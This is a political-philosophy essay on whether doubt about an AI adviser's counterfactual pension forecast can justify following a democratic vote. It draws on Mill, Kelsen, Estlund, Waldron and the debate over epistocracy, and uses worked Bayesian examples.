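# The symmetry objection to defending democracy by appeal to humility about AI advice

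## Voters, an AI policy adviser and the appeal to humility

Democracies let citizens or their elected representatives settle questions that some people know much more about than others. Critics since Plato have found this strange, and democrats have often answered with an appeal to humility, arguing that the experts may be mistaken, so the people's choice should stand. The symmetry objection is that the people may be mistaken too, so doubt alone favours neither side. The exchange is old, but artificial intelligence (AI) gives it a new setting, because an AI system that forecasts the effects of policies can estimate how much a country loses by ignoring its advice.

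In a hypothetical case, a country votes on two pension plans and a majority chooses plan D. The pension ministry also consults an AI system, which recommends plan A and estimates that it would leave the average household $1,000 a year better off than D. The government can lawfully enact either plan and has to pick one. Some citizens will say that the vote settles the matter whatever the figure. Others will say that the country should not set aside its own vote because of a forecast, since nobody can know what A would really do. This second argument is the humility defence, which holds that a democratic choice should stand because nobody can be sure that a rival recommendation is better.

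Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* reviews several proposals for AI in politics that go well beyond advice. In 2018 a chatbot named Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency, and developers in New Zealand built a bot named SAM with similar intentions. The physicist César Hidalgo wants to give each citizen a personal bot, trained on that citizen's views, that would negotiate legislation with everyone else's bots. The writer Jamie Susskind imagines a "data democracy" in which records of travel, purchases and online searches supplement or replace votes. Lechterman adds an extreme case, "algocracy", in which a powerful system governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good and need not follow popular preferences.

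Public opinion is less hostile to such ideas than one might expect. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by researchers at IE University, where he teaches, in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did more than 75 per cent of Chinese respondents, 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons. But supporting the idea in a survey doesn't commit anyone to voting for it, and Lechterman notes that no chatbot candidate has yet won an election. More modest tools are more widely used. Revel and Pénigaud's *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025) reports that policy-makers around the world have used platforms such as Polis and Remesh, which collect citizens' opinions in their own words and use algorithms to look for common ground. Governments use these platforms to learn what people think, whereas the adviser in the pension case predicts what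 a plan would do. This is more awkward for a democrat, because the adviser's advice can contradict a vote outright.

### What the $1,000 figure claims

The $1,000 figure is a counterfactual estimate: an estimate of what would happen under a policy not adopted, or of how much the outcomes of two policies would differ. Suppose the adviser forecasts an average household income of $30,000 a year under D and $31,000 under A, a gap of $1,000. The country enacts D, and ten years later its statisticians find that the average household has $29,500. The forecast for D was $500 too high, but the statistics on D can't show whether the forecast gap was right. A slump may have taken $500 from every household and would have done the same under A, in which case A would have brought in $30,500 and the adviser was right about the difference. Or A may have relied more heavily on the stock market, in which case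 the slump would have reduced incomes under A to $28,500, and the voters did better by $1,000 than the adviser would have done.

Enacting A would not have helped, because then nobody would have seen D. Comparing incomes before and after the reform does not help much either, since incomes change for many reasons besides pensions. Nobody can check a counterfactual estimate directly, because a country carries out only one plan and the estimate concerns the difference between that plan and one that was never carried out.

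Economists can still gather indirect evidence. They can study a country that adopted something like A, run A in one region for a few years, or check whether the adviser's model would have predicted the effects of earlier reforms. But each method relies on an assumption (that the other country is similar enough, that a regional trial behaves like a national scheme, or that the next thirty years will resemble the last thirty), and anyone who doubts the estimate can doubt that assumption instead. The $1,000 figure is therefore more than a guess, but it is not a measurement.

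It also matters whether the adviser's supporters are making a general claim or a claim about one decision. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, draw this distinction for a related counterfactual, that people would be better off if they had a say in the rules that constrain an AI system. This could mean that people typically fare better that way, or that they would in this case. In the pension example, "Plans the adviser prefers usually do better than plans the voters prefer" is a general claim. A long run of past advice could give it some support, although every entry in that record would rest on a comparison with a plan nobody tried. "A would do better than D" concerns one decision, and a good record makes it more probable but does not confirm it.

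### What the vote is worth, and what the adviser may do

Whether the $1,000 should matter depends on why one values the vote. A decision procedure can have instrumental value because of its outcomes, and intrinsic value apart from them, for example because it treats citizens as equals. Lechterman describes philosophers as divided along these lines. Instrumentalists support democracy because it tends to protect rights, keep the peace and spread prosperity better than its rivals. He argues that they have no principled objection to a system that does better still. If the problems of bias, hacking and manipulation were ever overcome, a consistent instrumentalist would have to consider it a moral obligation to hand political decisions over to AI.

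Those who give voting intrinsic value are in a better position. They can accept the $1,000 in full and still support D, because they think a political order in which everyone has an equal say is worth more than the money. Lechterman doubts that this position is as secure as it looks. A common objection to rule by the wise is that it ranks some citizens above others, but an AI system is not a citizen. It would not live among the people it governs or enjoy social privileges from its power. He finds more promise in the idea that people would feel alienated from laws that did not come from their own agency, but he admits that nobody knows how much this interest matters compared with large gains in justice.

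The humility defence attracts people who care about results but would rather not hand decisions to an AI. Doubt about the AI's forecasts seems to spare them from choosing between the two. The defence is therefore an instrumental argument, and a citizen who thinks the vote is binding whatever its effects does not need it.

An adviser's single recommendation leaves others free to accept or reject it, while standing authority is a lasting power to decide. The country could create such authority by passing a law under which the adviser's plan replaces the voters' plan whenever the estimated gain exceeds, say, $500 a household. A government that enacts A once needs good reason to believe one estimate, but a parliament that passes the law needs reason to trust the adviser on future questions that nobody has yet framed. Revel and Pénigaud draw a similar line for AI summaries of public opinion, which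 they think should serve as compasses that suggest a direction and never as a means of making binding decisions. Their reason is that the collective will has no single correct description for a machine to find. Household incomes do have one, so that reason does not apply to them, but the distinction between advising and binding still does.

A recommendation need not conflict with democracy. If citizens read the adviser's estimate, change their minds and vote for A, the vote matches the advice. The conflict in the pension case arises only if the government means to enact A against the vote. The government, not the adviser, would then be forcing citizens to live under a plan they rejected. Steingrüber and Baum make the same point about AI systems that prevent their users from doing something. They argue that if this is coercion, the people or organisation who set the system's rules are the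 ones coercing, and the system is their instrument.

### Fallibility, values and forecasts

People who appeal to humility have different doubts in mind. Some mean that anyone may be mistaken about anything. Others mean that nobody can prove which values are correct, or that nobody can foresee how a society will respond to a policy. These doubts have different sources and support different conclusions, and a speaker can easily shift from one to another.

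The classic text on general human fallibility is the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion because he is sure it is false treats his own certainty as absolute. He noted that whole ages have held opinions that later ages found absurd, and he thought the court that condemned Socrates honestly believed him guilty. An admirer of Mill might conclude that a government so liable to error should not override a vote because an AI advised it to.

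Mill himself raised an objection to such reasoning. Governments have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody infers that they should levy no taxes and fight no wars. If the possibility of error ruled out action, people would neglect all their interests. Mill accepts that fallible people must act, but he distinguishes presuming an opinion true because it has survived every opportunity to refute it from presuming it true in order to prevent its refutation. He holds that we are entitled to act on an opinion because people are free to contradict it.

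Applied to pensions, this argument counts equally against a government that hides the adviser's estimate from the public and one that forbids economists to attack it. It does not settle which plan to enact, because citizens remain free to argue for either plan whichever one is enacted. Mill had no special confidence in majorities. He thought the power to silence dissent at least as harmful when public opinion supports it as when public opinion opposes it. Anyone who wants to use his argument to defend the vote therefore needs a further premise about why the voters' fallibility should trouble us less than the adviser's.

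Doubt about values has a different history. Its best-known advocate in democratic theory is the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who wrote in the shadow of fascism, Nazism and Soviet communism. Kelsen (1948), in *Absolutism and Relativism in Philosophy and Politics*, associated belief in absolute truths and values with autocracy, and the belief that truths and values are relative with democracy. On this view, it would be odd to let everyone else outvote people who could know the absolute good, but if nobody can know it, nobody has a right to rule over the rest. Scholars disagree about how closely Kelsen meant to connect relativism and democracy. *Relativism and Leadership in Hans Kelsen's Theory of Democracy* (2026), a chapter in a volume on his constitutional thought, stresses that he spoke of "congeniality" and denied any necessary logical link. Sferrazza Papa (2023), in *Compromised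 truth*, reads him as holding that democratic pluralism and relativism each require the other.

In *Kelsen on Democracy and Majority Decision*, Lagerspetz reconstructs the argument that Kelsen wanted to defeat. Political decisions should promote the common good, it is possible to know what the common good is, some people know more about it than others, and decision-makers who know more are likelier to promote it. So those who know more should decide, as captains and doctors do. Kelsen rejected the claim that anyone can know the common good. Lagerspetz thinks this reply fails for two reasons. First, captains and doctors need only ordinary, fallible knowledge to deserve a hearing, so pointing out that nothing is certain does not weaken their authority. Second, a relativism strong enough to deny even ordinary knowledge of values also applies to the principle that all political convictions deserve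 equal treatment, so it weakens the case for democracy as much as the case against it. This is the symmetry objection applied to values instead of forecasts, and it seems to me hard for Kelsen to answer. Lagerspetz prefers another of Kelsen's arguments, which does not depend on relativism. It holds that majority rule minimizes the number of people who can end up living under decisions they oppose.

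Kelsen's doubt also does not extend to the adviser's figure. According to the 2026 chapter on his relativism, he thought that judgements of value were subjective and that judgements of fact were objective because they could be verified. The claim that A would raise incomes by $1,000 is a factual one, although nobody can verify it directly. A follower of Kelsen could say that the figure does not prove that incomes are what matters, but he would have no special reason to say that it is wrong.

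Steingrüber and Baum offer a more careful version of the appeal to uncertain values. They ask whether experts in ethics or the people affected by AI systems should choose the norms that constrain those systems. They call the first approach epistocratic. Reasonable people disagree deeply about such norms, and Steingrüber and Baum regard uncertainty as the rational response. This includes uncertainty about whether there is a correct answer, whether there is only one, and how anyone could find out. If we were certain of the right norms, we could justify imposing them by showing that they are right. Since we are not certain, there is what they call a "justificatory gap". Democratic approaches aim to fill it with a different justification, that everyone affected had a say.

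Uncertainty plays a smaller role here than it did for Kelsen. It removes one possible justification for overruling people, but the vote must still be justified by the fact that it includes them. Steingrüber and Baum are unsure that it can be. Democratic procedures have normative assumptions of their own, such as the equality of votes, which someone might reasonably reject. There may also be other ways to decide under moral uncertainty. One is a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness": weight each moral theory by its plausibility, score every option under every theory, and choose the option with the highest weighted total. Experts could apply this rule without consulting anyone. Steingrüber and Baum end by suggesting a mixture of expert judgement and public participation rather than a vote alone.

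The remaining doubt is about prediction, and it is the one most people have in mind when they hear that an AI has estimated the cost of a pension reform to the nearest thousand dollars. The economist Friedrich Hayek famously raised it against central planning. He argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, much of it local and fleeting, and that no planner can gather it in one place. *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, by the political philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2023), makes a bold version of the argument about AI. Innerarity argues that better data and faster computers will not remove the obstacle, because a decision is political when it is still unclear what to do after everyone has consulted the experts and run the numbers. "Democracy exists because of not knowing," he writes. In his account,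 pluralism, open criticism and the habit of reviewing old agreements are ways for a society to protect itself against its own errors.

Parts of Innerarity's argument are out of date. He describes AI as a matter of "if… then" rules and binary categories that cannot cope with anything vague. Revel and Pénigaud, writing two years later, discuss language models that take in people's views in ordinary prose, prompt them to reconsider and summarise large numbers of replies. These systems may have other faults, but they can accept ambiguous input. His other claim, that social life stays uncertain after all the analysis is done, is stronger because it does not depend on the state of the technology. But it applies equally to anyone choosing a pension plan, with or without a computer. Innerarity does not rely on this claim alone. He also thinks that democracies often decide better than their rivals,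 and that their legitimacy comes from the people's authorisation, not from the quality of the decisions.

### The doubt at issue

Applied to AI advice, the symmetry objection concerns doubt about predicted outcomes. Two assumptions exclude the other doubts from the pension case.

The adviser honestly reports the estimate that its evidence best supports, its developer has no stake in plan A, and nobody has tampered with it. Real advisers may fall short of this, and the defects that Lechterman lists, from biased data to hacking, are good reasons for caution. But a citizen who rejects advice because she suspects a trick is relying on distrust of the adviser, which, unlike general uncertainty, can be one-sided. To justify that distrust, she would need evidence about this system and the people behind it.

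In the example, the users of the advice also agree that a pension plan is better if it leaves the average household better off. This is a large simplification, because pension politics is mostly about who pays and who receives, and an average can rise while poor pensioners lose. Somebody who opposes A for that reason may be right, but she is objecting to the measure, and she could still object if the $1,000 were certain. Her objection concerns values, as did the disputes that occupied Kelsen.

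Even given honesty and agreement, the adviser can be wrong for ordinary reasons. It may misjudge wage growth, workers may retire earlier than it expects once the rules change, or a later parliament may heavily amend plan A. The only question left is whether its estimates are right. People who defend D by appeal to humility therefore have to explain why doubt about the $1,000 should count in favour of D, when the voters who chose D could not see both futures either.

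## The objection step by step

The voters and the adviser disagree about the gap between household incomes under A and under D. The adviser puts it at $1,000 in A's favour, and the voters, if they chose D because they expected it to leave households better off, put it below zero. The symmetry objection applies the same doubt to both opinions. In the pension case it runs as follows:

1. The case for A is an estimate of the difference between what A and D would bring the average household.
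2. That estimate may be wrong.
3. It may be wrong in either direction. D may be better than the adviser's figures imply, and it may also be worse.
4. Doubt about the estimate therefore lowers confidence that A is the better plan, but does not by itself change which plan the evidence favours.
5. Anyone who prefers D therefore needs a further premise besides doubt.

Probabilities can illustrate the last step. Suppose a citizen reads the adviser's report and becomes 80 per cent sure that A is the better plan. Ignoring exact ties, she is then 20 per cent sure that D is better. A friend reminds her how often forecasts fail, and her confidence in A drops to 60 per cent and then to 50. Her confidence in D is now also 50 per cent, but more talk of failed forecasts will not raise it further, because the failure of forecasts is no evidence for D. To go above 50 per cent, she needs some reason to think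 that D would do better.

The objection concludes only that uncertainty about A is not a reason to choose D. D may still be the right choice, and the citizens may have excellent reasons for it. The dispute over giving more power to informed voters, to which Ingham, Wiens and Gibbons have contributed, contains a parallel exchange.

### Where the steps are open to dispute

The case for A is an estimate of a difference, which affects how much doubt is reasonable. People who distrust economic forecasts usually have levels in mind, such as what households will earn in ten years. Suppose the adviser's forecast of household income is typically off by $3,000 under either plan. If the two errors were uncorrelated, the typical error in the gap would be about $4,200, and a forecast gap of $1,000 would be weak evidence that one plan is better. But a recession or a burst of inflation would throw off both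 forecasts similarly. If the correlation between the errors is 0.95, the typical error in the gap is only about $950. A critic can therefore be right that nobody can forecast incomes a decade ahead and still exaggerate the doubt about which plan is better. The critic would do better to look for something that would affect one plan and not the other.

The estimate may be wrong, but that doesn't mean it is wrong about which plan is better. If the true gap is $600, the adviser was off by $400 and A is still the better plan. The error matters to the choice only if the adviser overstated the gap by more than $1,000.

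The claim that the error may go in either direction is easier to challenge. Almost any estimate could be too high or too low, but the two errors need not be equally likely. If the adviser had recommended twenty earlier reforms and overstated the gains from eighteen of them, a citizen would have good reason to think the $1,000 is too high, and her doubt could support D. But she would then be relying on evidence about this adviser, not on the general thought that forecasts are uncertain. A humility defender who wants to attack the objection here has to produce such evidence.

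The claim that doubt leaves the favoured plan unchanged depends on what the citizen believed before she heard the advice and on how she chooses under uncertainty. A calculation can show how much her earlier beliefs matter. On the second point, the objection assumes that she compares the average outcome she expects from each plan. If she fears a loss of $500 more than she values a gain of $500, she might choose D even though she expects A to do slightly better. That may be reasonable, but the case for D then needs her attitude to losses as a further premise. She would also need to believe that A is riskier than D, because winning a vote does not make a plan safe.

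If the earlier claims are true, the conclusion follows. The objection leaves open which further premise the defender should choose and whether that premise is any good.

### The arithmetic of doubt

The numbers in this calculation are invented for the pension case. Let *d* be the adviser's estimate of the gap and *s* the typical size of its error. The citizen's prior is what she believed about the gap before she saw the estimate. Let *m* be the middle of that prior and *t* its spread. If *m* is zero, she leans towards neither plan. If *t* is $500, she thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the true gap is within $500 of *m*.

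The standard way to combine two uncertain figures is to average them, giving each a weight that shrinks with the square of its uncertainty. The estimate gets the weight 1/*s*² and the prior gets 1/*t*². Multiplying everything by *s*²*t*² turns the weighted average into a simpler form:

revised estimate = (*t*²*d* + *s*²*m*) / (*t*² + *s*²)

This assumes that errors follow a bell curve, that the adviser is as likely to guess too high as too low, and that its errors are unrelated to the citizen's. With *d* = 1,000, *s* = 1,000, *t* = 500 and *m* = 0, the numerator is 250,000 × 1,000 and the denominator is 1,250,000, so the revised estimate is $200. The citizen should be about 67 per cent confident that A is better. Allowing for doubt makes the estimated gain $800 smaller than the adviser's figure, which is a real concession to the humility defence, but A is still ahead.

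Larger errors shrink the figure further. In the table, *t* stays at $500. The second and third columns describe a citizen with no prior leaning, and the last column gives the leaning towards D needed to reverse the choice.

| Typical error in the estimate | Revised estimate in A's favour | Confidence that A is better | Prior leaning towards D that would reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $500 | 92% | more than $1,000 |
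| $1,000 | $200 | 67% | more than $250 |
| $2,000 | $59 | 55% | more than $63 |
| $5,000 | $10 | 51% | more than $10 |

For a citizen with no prior leaning, more error moves the estimate towards zero but never past it. The revised estimate turns negative only if *t*²*d* + *s*²*m* is below zero. When the typical error is $1,000, *m* must be below −250, which means the citizen must already have believed that D was better by more than $250.

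The last column also helps to explain why the humility defence appeals to people. The worse the adviser's forecasts, the weaker the prior opinion needed to justify D. Take a citizen who thought D better by $100 before she saw the report. If the typical error is $1,000, she should now think A better by $120. If it is $2,000, she should think D better by about $35. It is rational for her doubt about the adviser to change her choice, but it does so by returning her to an opinion she already held. Her neighbour, who began by thinking A better by $100, can have the same doubts and will still prefer A however large they become.

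It matters where the citizen's opinion of D came from. If she has studied earlier pension reforms, that evidence supports D and she can cite it. If she has merely grown used to the idea of D, humility should make her doubt her own opinion as well as the adviser's, and in the formula self-doubt means a larger *t*. Doubting the adviser moves her estimate away from the adviser's figure, while doubting herself moves it closer. Suppose she has no leaning and her *t* is $5,000, which means she thinks the gap could be almost any size. If the adviser's typical error is still $1,000, her revised estimate is $962, nearly the adviser's figure. If she instead doubles both *s* and *t*, the revised estimate remains exactly $200 and her confidence in A falls from 67 to 59 per cent, but she should still expect A to do better.

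The result does not depend on the bell curve. It requires only that errors in either direction are equally likely, that larger errors are rarer than smaller ones, and that the citizen began with no leaning. When the adviser reports a gap of $1,000 in A's favour, it is wrong by $700 if the true gap is $300 in A's favour, and by $1,300 if the true gap is $300 in D's favour. The smaller error is more likely, so the report makes the gap in A's favour more probable than the gap in D's favour. The same holds for a gap of any size, so the revised estimate can't come out in favour of D.

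This objection does not show that the country should follow the AI. If the adviser's figure carries no information and the citizen had no leaning to begin with, her revised estimate is zero and she should be indifferent between the plans. Arguing that the country should follow the AI because voters are ignorant makes the humility defender's mistake in reverse. The vote may also be evidence. If it were equivalent to an estimate of $1,000 in D's favour, with the same typical error as the adviser's, the two estimates would cancel, and a citizen with no other information would end up with an estimate of zero. But doubt about the voters and doubt about the adviser may not be equal, in which case the estimates would not cancel.

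### A coin instead of a vote

Suppose that nobody has any idea which of two pension plans is better, and that each voter is as likely to be wrong as right. A majority vote is then no more likely to pick the better plan than a minister who flips a coin. If ignorance were the only reason to follow the vote, the country could skip the vote and let the minister flip the coin. Almost nobody would accept this. Those who refuse must either think that the voters know something or value the vote for a reason unrelated to ignorance.

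In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund used the coin against a different view, which he calls fair proceduralism. On this view, democratic decisions deserve obedience because the procedure is fair to everyone, rather than because it tends to produce good decisions. If fairness means giving everyone an equal chance to influence the result, he argues, a coin is perfectly fair, since nobody has any influence at all. It would also be cheaper than holding televised debates and votes. Yet people find it impossible to accept as a way of making laws. Estlund thinks this is because we want the procedure to take account of people's views, which we expect to be at least somewhat better than a coin.

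Estlund's account of how people come to appeal to fairness closely fits the humility defence. He imagines a group deciding whether to hike across an island. If everyone agrees that the hike is a good idea, they go. If they disagree but recognise an expert among them, they ask the expert. If they recognise no expert, they may still agree that sending scouts ahead would lead to a sensible decision. They fall back on a procedure whose one merit is fairness only when they can't agree on any way of finding the right answer. A defender who says that nobody knows what A would do or whose forecasts to trust is in the same position. Estlund argues that fairness alone doesn't lead her to a vote. He defines full fairness as blindness to every feature of the people involved, and majority rule is not blind to how people voted. Once the group has given up every view about what makes a decision good, it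 has no reason left to count preferences.

Fairness may seem to require so little only because Estlund defined it that way, and he partly concedes this. He allows that a proceduralist could add that outcomes should reflect what more people prefer. He points out that this is still a standard for judging results, though a modest one, and he thinks the real debate is about which of these standards are too controversial to rely on. The concession matters for the pension case because it lets someone prefer the vote to the coin without claiming that voters are wise. She can prefer it because more people want D, and that reason would be just as good if everyone knew exactly what each plan would do.

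Estlund's positive view offers another way to reject the coin. He compares democracy with trial by jury. A verdict binds the jailer even if the jury was mistaken, but it would hardly do so if juries decided at random. Similarly, he argues, a democratic law can bind people who rightly think it unjust, because the procedure does better than chance in a way that all reasonable citizens could acknowledge. The symmetry objection does not apply to this defence of following voters who may be wrong, because the defence assumes that voters know something, not that nobody knows. In a later summary, *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund acknowledges the obvious challenge of explaining why the masses should be any good at discovering the right answers. His defence needs such an explanation, whereas the humility defence was attractive partly because it seemed to need none.

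### Counting each person's judgement

Proceduralists reply that a vote, unlike a coin toss, counts each person's judgement. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gave the best-known version of this reply in *Law and Disagreement*. In the central passage, quoted in Eisgruber's *Democracy and Disagreement* (2002), Waldron argues that majority decision gives each person's view equal weight in selecting the group's view, and that giving votes equal weight "is a way of respecting persons". For Waldron, majority rule is more than a convenient way to get people to act together.

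Waldron also had a more technical answer, that majority rule gives each person a greater chance of determining the outcome than a lottery that draws one citizen's vote at random and follows it. Estlund (2000) considers this argument in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*. In a committee of three, if the other two members are each equally likely to vote either way, they will split half of the time, so each member has a one-in-two chance of casting the deciding vote. Drawing one ballot gives each member a one-in-three chance. With 101 members, on the same assumption, the chances are about 8 per cent under majority rule and 1 per cent under the lottery. Both methods give members an equal chance of deciding the outcome, but that chance is greater under majority rule.

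Estlund accepts the mathematics and asks why the chance of being decisive should matter so much. A coin toss gives nobody that chance, yet it treats everyone alike and gives everyone an equal chance of getting the plan they want. If being decisive were so valuable, that would be a reason for tiny legislatures, because the chance of being decisive falls as the assembly grows. Among a million voters it would be below 0.1 per cent, even if the others were evenly balanced.

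In his 2008 book, Estlund tests the claim about respect with a stranger, imagined case, in which citizens' views are no better than random and discussion does not improve them. Everyone throws darts at a board marked with the rival plans, and they adopt the plan that gets the most darts. Everyone has an equal opportunity to use whatever skill they have. He asks why we should prefer a contest of persuasion to a contest of darts. He suspects that we value a fair hearing because we think it makes the decision more responsive to good reasons, and that we would see little value in it if it didn't.

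The dartboard does not settle the matter, because being able to throw a dart is not the same as being asked what one thinks. A person might reasonably resent not being asked, even if her opinion would not have improved the result. Estlund gives an example that helps the proceduralist. A man asks a friend never to invite him to dinner merely because he would like to be invited. The friend guesses, correctly, that he would like an invitation, and invites him for that reason. The guest has got what he wanted, but he can still complain that the friend did not take him at his word. Estlund uses the example to explain why a government should count votes rather than infer people's preferences from a very accurate poll. It also suggests that acting on what people say can matter apart from whether it brings about the best result. If so, a government that enacts A because it thinks the voters really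 wanted higher incomes has wronged them to some degree, even if it is right about their wishes and about the effect on incomes.

Whoever wins this argument, the proceduralist relies on equality rather than doubt. Counting each person's judgement would show them the same respect whether the $1,000 became certain or the adviser's figure became worthless. This appeal to equality is part of the intrinsic value of voting, which the humility defence was supposed not to rely on.

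The two can still work together. Suppose a citizen thinks that settling the question by an equal vote is worth a loss of up to $300 a year for the average household. If she believed the adviser's $1,000, she would have to favour A. If she starts with no leaning and thinks the adviser's typical error is $1,000, her revised estimate is $200, and she can favour D. Her doubt makes a difference by lowering the estimated cost of respecting the vote, but only because she already put a value on the vote. A citizen who gave the procedure no weight of its own would choose A even at $200.

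### "Nobody may override it"

A humility defender may protest that this misses her point. She claims that nobody is entitled to set aside the vote, and that a modest person would recognise this. She never claimed that D was at least as good a plan as A. On her view, humility is about one's standing to decide for others, whatever the size of the expected gain.

This is a better position, and Estlund has defended a form of it. He calls the inference from "she knows best" to "she should rule" the expert/boss fallacy, and his answer to anyone who commits it is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A defender of democracy can fairly put this question to a minister who wants to enact A. But the question would be just as fair if the minister were certain with good reason, because knowledge alone doesn't confer authority, so the defender is no longer arguing from doubt.

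Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, a conference paper, makes the separation explicit. He supposes that some people are better than others at making political decisions, and asks what objection would remain to giving them more power. He suggests a right against what he calls asymmetrical subjection. In a democracy, citizens are subject to one another's power, because majorities make coercive laws, but no one has legal power over another person who lacks the same power in return. Giving some people extra votes destroys that balance, even if those people must obey the laws they make. He contrasts a vote on street names, which may give nobody power over anyone else, with a vote on speed limits, which the police will enforce. A pension plan resembles the speed limit, since it determines what people must pay. If the ministers enact A against the vote, then even if the forecast has no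 faults, the voters can complain that the ministers have taken a power over them that they do not have over the ministers.

The defender might try to reintroduce doubt about who counts as an expert. Citizens disagree about whose judgement to trust, and perhaps nobody may impose a plan on people who reasonably reject the claim to expertise behind it. Estlund's book lends this idea some support with a religious example. Even if the Pope has direct knowledge of God's will, it does not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because reasonable people may reject the claim to knowledge even if it is true.

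But this argument has its own symmetry problem, which Estlund had already raised against Waldron. Waldron seemed to hold that power is legitimate only if it has a basis that nobody can reasonably reject, and also that reasonable people can reject every account of justice, fairness and legitimacy. If both claims are true, no power is legitimate. That includes majority rule, because people can reasonably dispute its authority too. In the pension case, the citizens who voted for A will have to live under D. If nobody may impose a disputed plan on anyone, the majority may not impose D on them.

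In response, Waldron proposed keeping the demand for a justification acceptable to all as a condition of people's duty to obey the law, but dropping it as a condition of the state's right to enforce the law. Estlund objects that the state could then have enforced the best laws from the start, without a vote. He thinks Waldron should instead admit that disagreement has limits, and that at least some principle for settling disputes is beyond reasonable objection. Someone who defends democracy by appeal to humility and takes this advice must name and defend such a principle, and the obvious candidate is an equal say for everyone.

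The symmetry objection is different from the "asymmetry objection" to political liberalism, the doctrine that the state should justify its laws in terms that all reasonable citizens can accept. Critics who raise the asymmetry objection ask why disagreement about the good life should restrain the state when disagreement about justice does not.

Even the right against unequal subjection may not protect every vote. Estlund compares it with the right against paternalism, which protects adults from interference for their own good but has an exception for people whose competence falls far enough short, most clearly children. Countries already deny children the vote, apparently for a similar reason. Estlund infers that a promised improvement doesn't normally justify unequal power, but that a large enough gap in competence might. He adds that the people overruled must also fall below some threshold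 of competence, so an excellent adviser would not be enough if the voters were reasonably good. A defender who accepts this kind of exception can't ignore the forecasts entirely, because she has to know roughly how badly the voters choose and how much better the adviser would do.

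## The parallel dispute over giving more power to informed voters

Philosophers were debating how well citizens choose, and who might choose better, long before anyone proposed consulting an AI. The debate concerns epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people judged more knowledgeable or competent. Its advocates defend it on instrumental grounds, because they expect it to produce better decisions. Their argument relies on a counterfactual estimate much like the AI adviser's, since a country that lets everyone vote never finds out how it would have fared if only its well-informed citizens had chosen its policies.

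Epistocrats start from the finding that many citizens know very little about the parties and policies they vote on, and they have proposed several remedies. Mill wanted every citizen to have at least one vote and the better educated to have more. Jason Brennan, who wrote *Against Democracy* (2016), has discussed an exam that people would have to pass before voting, and a council, open to anyone who passes a test, that could strike down laws but not make them.

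### Estlund's demographic objection

In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund tries to answer Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes without denying that education helps. He accepts that a well-educated population (he mentions literacy, some history and economics, and a grasp of how one's government works) will tend to rule more wisely, other things equal. But that claim is about what happens when more people get an education, while Mill's proposal compares educated citizens with their neighbours, who may differ from them in other ways too. Estlund imagines that the people who seek education happen to be more racist than others and remain so afterwards. Their racism might cancel whatever wisdom their education gave them. He calls this the demographic objection.

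If the educated are disproportionately white, male and rich, an epistocrat can propose giving the extra votes to a subset of educated people in which every race, class and gender has its proportionate share. A doubter may ask about religion, and officials can correct for that too. But she may also suspect that the chosen group contains too many racists, which nobody can check reliably, or that educated people tend to have some harmful trait that nobody has thought of yet. Estlund's example is that the educated might be more sexually frustrated than other people and so govern like puritans.

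Estlund does not claim that the educated have such a flaw. His conclusion depends on the principle, illustrated by his example of the Pope, that political power needs a justification no reasonable citizen could reject. A citizen who suspects a hidden bias may be mistaken, but her suspicion is not crazy, given the history of privileged groups in power. Literacy tests, for example, kept poor black citizens in the American South from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned the tests.

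This standard is generous to objectors, because a suspicion can defeat a proposal without any estimate of how likely it is to be true. Anyone who takes the symmetry objection seriously will want to know whether a suspicion could defeat equal voting in the same way.

### Patients who take statins

In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021), Ingham and Wiens argue that Estlund was too cautious. In their view, epistocrats make an elementary mistake about cause and correlation, so the demographic objection does not depend on what a reasonable citizen might suspect. Ingham and Wiens call a vote correct if it goes to the best option by whatever standard the epistocrat prefers, and they reconstruct the epistocrat's reasoning in four steps. First, knowledge of the kind an exam can measure makes a person more likely to vote correctly. Second, people who have this knowledge are therefore more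 likely to vote correctly than people who lack it. Third, an electorate chosen by exam contains a larger share of knowledgeable people than one that includes everyone. Fourth, its average member is therefore more likely to vote correctly.

Ingham and Wiens accept that knowledge helps a person and that an exam would select knowledgeable people. But they deny that the effect of knowledge on a person shows how knowledgeable people compare with everyone else.

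They explain the error with statins, drugs that lower the risk of heart disease. Doctors prescribe statins mostly to people whose risk is high, so it would be foolish to conclude that the average person on statins has a lower risk than the average person who takes none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients have a 20 per cent chance of heart disease without the drug and 15 per cent with it, while everyone else has a 5 per cent chance. The drug lowers every patient's risk, yet patients who take it are still three times as likely as everyone else to develop heart disease.

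Voters could show the same pattern. Ingham and Wiens observe that one vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study the candidates. Those who do may be partisans who enjoy having their opinions confirmed or want material for arguments. Suppose that without information, partisans would vote correctly 45 per cent of the time, because they interpret everything in a biased way, and apathetic citizens 60 per cent of the time. Suppose too that information raises anyone's chance by 10 points, but only partisans acquire it. The informed then vote correctly 55 per cent of the time and the uninformed 60 per cent. An exam would select the group that votes worse, even though studying improved each member's chance of voting correctly.

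Ingham and Wiens use the word "confounder" for a factor, such as partisanship here, that affects both who becomes informed and, by a separate route, how people vote. Confounders can also work through opportunity. They imagine a country where the racial majority has better access to university, so its members do better on an economics exam. Party A is the correct choice at the next election, and Party B has a history of stirring up racial division. Prejudice might lead educated members of the majority to vote for B, which is the explanation critics of epistocracy usually give. But even if the majority has no prejudice, minority voters may distrust B because of its record and vote for A whichever party is better that year. Or more of them may work in unionised workplaces, where people favour A for its old links with the labour movement. In both of these cases, the people who fail the exam vote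 correctly for reasons unrelated to why A is the better party.

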